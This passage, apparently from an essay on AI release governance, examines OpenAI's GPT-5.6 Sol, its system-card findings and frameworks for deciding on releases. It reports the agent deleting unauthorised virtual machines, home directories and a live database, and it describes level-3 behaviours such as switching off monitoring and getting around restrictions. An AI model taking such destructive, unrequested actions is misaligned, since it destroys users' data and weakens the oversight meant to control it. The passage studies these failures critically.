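OpenAI also played down an increase in fabricated facts, partly because the grader for that category was known to be less precise. This is reasonable, since an imprecise grader flags many replies that are fine. Douglas's distinction raises the question of whether OpenAI would have doubted the grader as readily if the measured rate of fabrication had fallen.

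### GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol is the best example of OpenAI finding a failure before release and accepting it. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July 2026, and people soon began using it as a coding agent on their own computers.

*GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's system card for an earlier coding model, had already listed deleted data as a high-impact failure and warned that a simple request such as "clean the folder" could hide a dangerous command. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a student reports that an earlier model, asked to remove unnecessary files from a project, deleted about 700 gigabytes from the laptop.

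Before releasing Sol, OpenAI used the new model to replay its own staff's coding sessions and graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off monitoring. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5 did, and monitoring of real use by staff showed a similar increase. OpenAI never saw Sol reach level 4, which requires a broader misaligned plan.

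In one internal case, a user gave Sol permission to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working folders. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. OpenAI thought Sol's greater persistence partly caused this, and that instructions to keep going could make the problem worse.

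A separate test measured whether models left users' existing changes alone while doing a task. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions to protect these changes, but it trained GPT-5.6 to do so without them.

OpenAI concluded that the absolute rates were low, and it advised users to supervise the agent, particularly on long tasks. In the system card's chart, one level 3 behaviour, getting around restrictions, occurs in roughly 1 in 400 cases. A firm whose staff start 1,000 similar tasks a day would see two or three cases a day. Most would not involve deleted files. Ordinary users might also see fewer cases, because OpenAI's staff often use settings that make Sol more persistent. Even so, OpenAI and the firm could disagree about whether the rate is low.

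*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, within a week of the release, three developers said Sol had destroyed their data. Joey Kudish said it finished a task correctly, then began a cleanup he had not requested and deleted files from his home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. He had backups. Bruno Lemos said it cleared the tables of a live database. Matt Shumer, an investor who had given it full access to his Mac, lost almost all his files.

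On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's work on its coding agent Codex, said that the company had investigated "a handful of reports". He said the deletions happened most often when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without a sandbox or automatic review (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Sol tried to change $HOME, the variable that stores the location of the home directory, to point to a temporary folder, but made a mistake and deleted the real home directory.

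### For and against the release

OpenAI's testing did much of what it was meant to do in this case. Staff knew about the danger, it appeared in the tests, a monitor detected it, and the company published a warning. The remaining question is whether OpenAI was right to accept the risk.

There are good arguments that it was. OpenAI found only a handful of cases and called them extremely rare. Sol was also useful. OpenAI said the model had sped up the company's own work considerably, and thought it was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. Withholding it would have left some of those flaws open for longer. Most users could protect themselves with a sandbox and backups. Vaughan (2026) says in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode with no sandbox. OpenAI says only that this was "most commonly" the case,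 so there may have been exceptions, but the safer settings evidently helped a lot.

Consent is a weaker defence than it looks, because Level 3 actions are by OpenAI's own definition ones that users don't expect, and many people who use a coding agent never read its system card. Anyone who relied on Lemos's database had no say in his settings. OpenAI said such deletions shouldn't happen even in the unprotected mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The advice to supervise the agent also fits badly with a product that people buy so they can leave it to work.

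The better criticism is that OpenAI had a third option, which was to make the model safer to use without withdrawing it. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that, after the complaints, OpenAI steered users towards safer settings and added safeguards. By 20 August it had changed Codex so that a deletion command checks its target first, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to the system card, reports that Codex was still running the July version of Sol on 6 August.

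Suppose Sol destroys a home directory in 1 of every 100,000 full-access sessions, at an average cost of $5,000. The expected loss is five cents a session. Almost any session is worth more than that, so releasing Sol is better than withholding it. Releasing it with a check that costs a fraction of a cent per session and prevents most of the loss is better still.

On the public evidence, releasing Sol was defensible, but releasing the full-access mode without a check on what the agent was about to delete was much less so. OpenAI may not have foreseen the particular mistake with $HOME, but it knew that its coding agents sometimes deleted the wrong things, and such a check doesn't require knowing why the agent chose a target.

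### Thresholds fixed in advance

Staff who decide what is acceptable after seeing the results will be tempted to choose a limit that the model meets. They can reduce this temptation by setting the limit beforehand, when they don't yet know which limits would allow the launch. Choosing the limit is still a value judgement, but they make it under less pressure.

OpenAI's main rules of this kind are in its Preparedness Framework, which it reduced to two thresholds in April 2025. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. GPT-5.6 Sol counted as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI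 designated Critical.

The framework's other tracked category is AI self-improvement. Deleting a programmer's files is far less serious than the harms the framework covers, so none of its thresholds applied to Sol's tendency to overstep. OpenAI measured how often Sol overstepped and judged the rates to be low, but it apparently published no limit for them.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public.

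Companies can also change their thresholds. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) describes a clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar protections. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Rewriting a rule just as a model approaches it invites suspicion, but OpenAI did apply the existing threshold to Astra two weeks later, somewhat to its own disadvantage.

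In February 2026, Anthropic walked back a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* reports that the company argued the world ends up less safe if one laboratory stops while its rivals race ahead. The revised policy relies more on regular published risk reports, and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

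The release rule shows when Anthropic's argument works. Suppose there is a probability *r* that a rival will cause the same harm whatever Anthropic does. Withholding then prevents only a share (1 − r) of the harm, and the threshold becomes:

D / (D + (1 − r)H)

With a ratio of 99:1 and a 90% chance that a rival causes the harm anyway, the risk threshold for release rises from 1% to about 9%, so a company that faces a 5% risk would now release.

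The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on *r*, which a company that wants to release has an incentive to overestimate. It also assumes that the company's own release doesn't make its rivals hurry. And if every company reasons this way, they may all release systems that each would have withheld if it could trust the others to wait. The argument therefore also supports rules that bind all of them.

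### Safety cases and outside reviewers

Staff can use a threshold to decide when they need strong safeguards, but someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. A safety case makes this judgement easier to examine. For Sol, it might have begun with the claim that the agent would destroy files outside the user's project in fewer than one in a million sessions. Its writers would then have divided this into smaller claims, such as that the sandbox is on by default, that it blocks such deletions, and that few users turn it off. A reviewer could have asked for evidence for each claim and noticed that the argument didn't cover users who turned the sandbox off.

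Writing the claim down would also have forced OpenAI to replace "low" with a number. OpenAI is still working on a framework for its safety cases.

Other industries have found that a safety case can fail if the people who write it already believe its conclusion. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

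Outside reviewers are less likely to share such assumptions. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. This should give them much better evidence than a customer's access would. The pilot's terms cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

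Review doesn't stop a launch unless somebody has the power to stop it. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o in April 2025, and managers overrode them. Even for severe risks, the company's leaders, who also answer for revenue and launch dates, can reject their safety advisers' recommendations. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a board committee oversee these decisions.

Such a process also depends on the staff who run it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several senior safety staff left at around that time, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Changes in staff can quickly change a company's safety process even when its written rules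 stay the same, though none of this shows that OpenAI's reviews got worse.

### Moving the decision to government

Senator Adam Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that companies shouldn't make these decisions alone. He cites social media as an example of what happens when Congress leaves technology companies to regulate themselves. He wants independent monitors inside every AI company, including those that wouldn't invite them.

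By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues describe important differences among them.

| Proposal | Who would test models | How the government would control releases |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or public use | It would set safety standards and could block a release |
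| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | An advanced model would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | It could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would bring a company's costs closer to the full cost of the harm. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the pace of OpenAI's recent releases, the first models covered by the new rules might be several generations ahead of the ones legislators had in mind.

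Government control also needs enough skilled people. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal body that tests advanced models, and one blueprint would make its assessments a condition of release. Commenting on that blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

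Regulators have biases too, because they get much more blame for approving a system that does serious harm than for delaying a safe one. The people who would have benefited from the safe system often don't know what they missed, so they are less likely to complain. A regulator may therefore give too little weight to *D*, just as a company may give too little weight to *H*.

The United States has already tried an informal version of this with GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems. But it has also called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment.

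The limited preview did not prevent the deletions. The government's main concern was apparently cybersecurity, and a model can meet a reasonable cybersecurity standard and still delete the wrong folder. If the government had assessed Sol more broadly, it might well have read the same system card and agreed that the rates were low. Moving the decision to government changes who weighs the risks and whom voters can hold responsible, but officials would still need to decide what rate is acceptable.

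### Rules and discretion

A fixed rule is hard to bend, but it covers only what its writers foresaw. A rule that blocked any model above a certain score for hacking would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery. Rules can also block the wrong systems. A limit on how often an agent acts without permission might block one that often tidies up formatting and allow one that rarely takes unrequested actions but sometimes deletes a database.

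People with discretion can respond to a danger that no rule mentions. OpenAI's leaders chose to pause training twice in 2026. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign. According to Axios, Toner thinks pacing should mean that laboratories give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period. But the people who judge whether they have had enough time also know what their competitors are about to release, and their judgement is most easily swayed when a launch is worth the most money.

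A company can limit this by letting people use their judgement only to stop a release. Staff would have to stop any release that fails a threshold fixed in advance, and a named person who doesn't depend on the launch could also stop one that passes. To release a model that had failed, the company would first have to change the threshold, publish the change and explain it. If a tester's concern about a small problem delayed a new chatbot, a sales manager couldn't overrule the delay because of a signed contract.

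This would delay some safe systems because of worries that turned out to be mistaken. If the ratio of *H* to *D* is 99:1, a company should accept up to 99 needless delays to prevent one unsafe release, but if it is 9:1, no more than nine. An office agent that can only draft emails shouldn't have the same rule as one that can run a hospital's computers.
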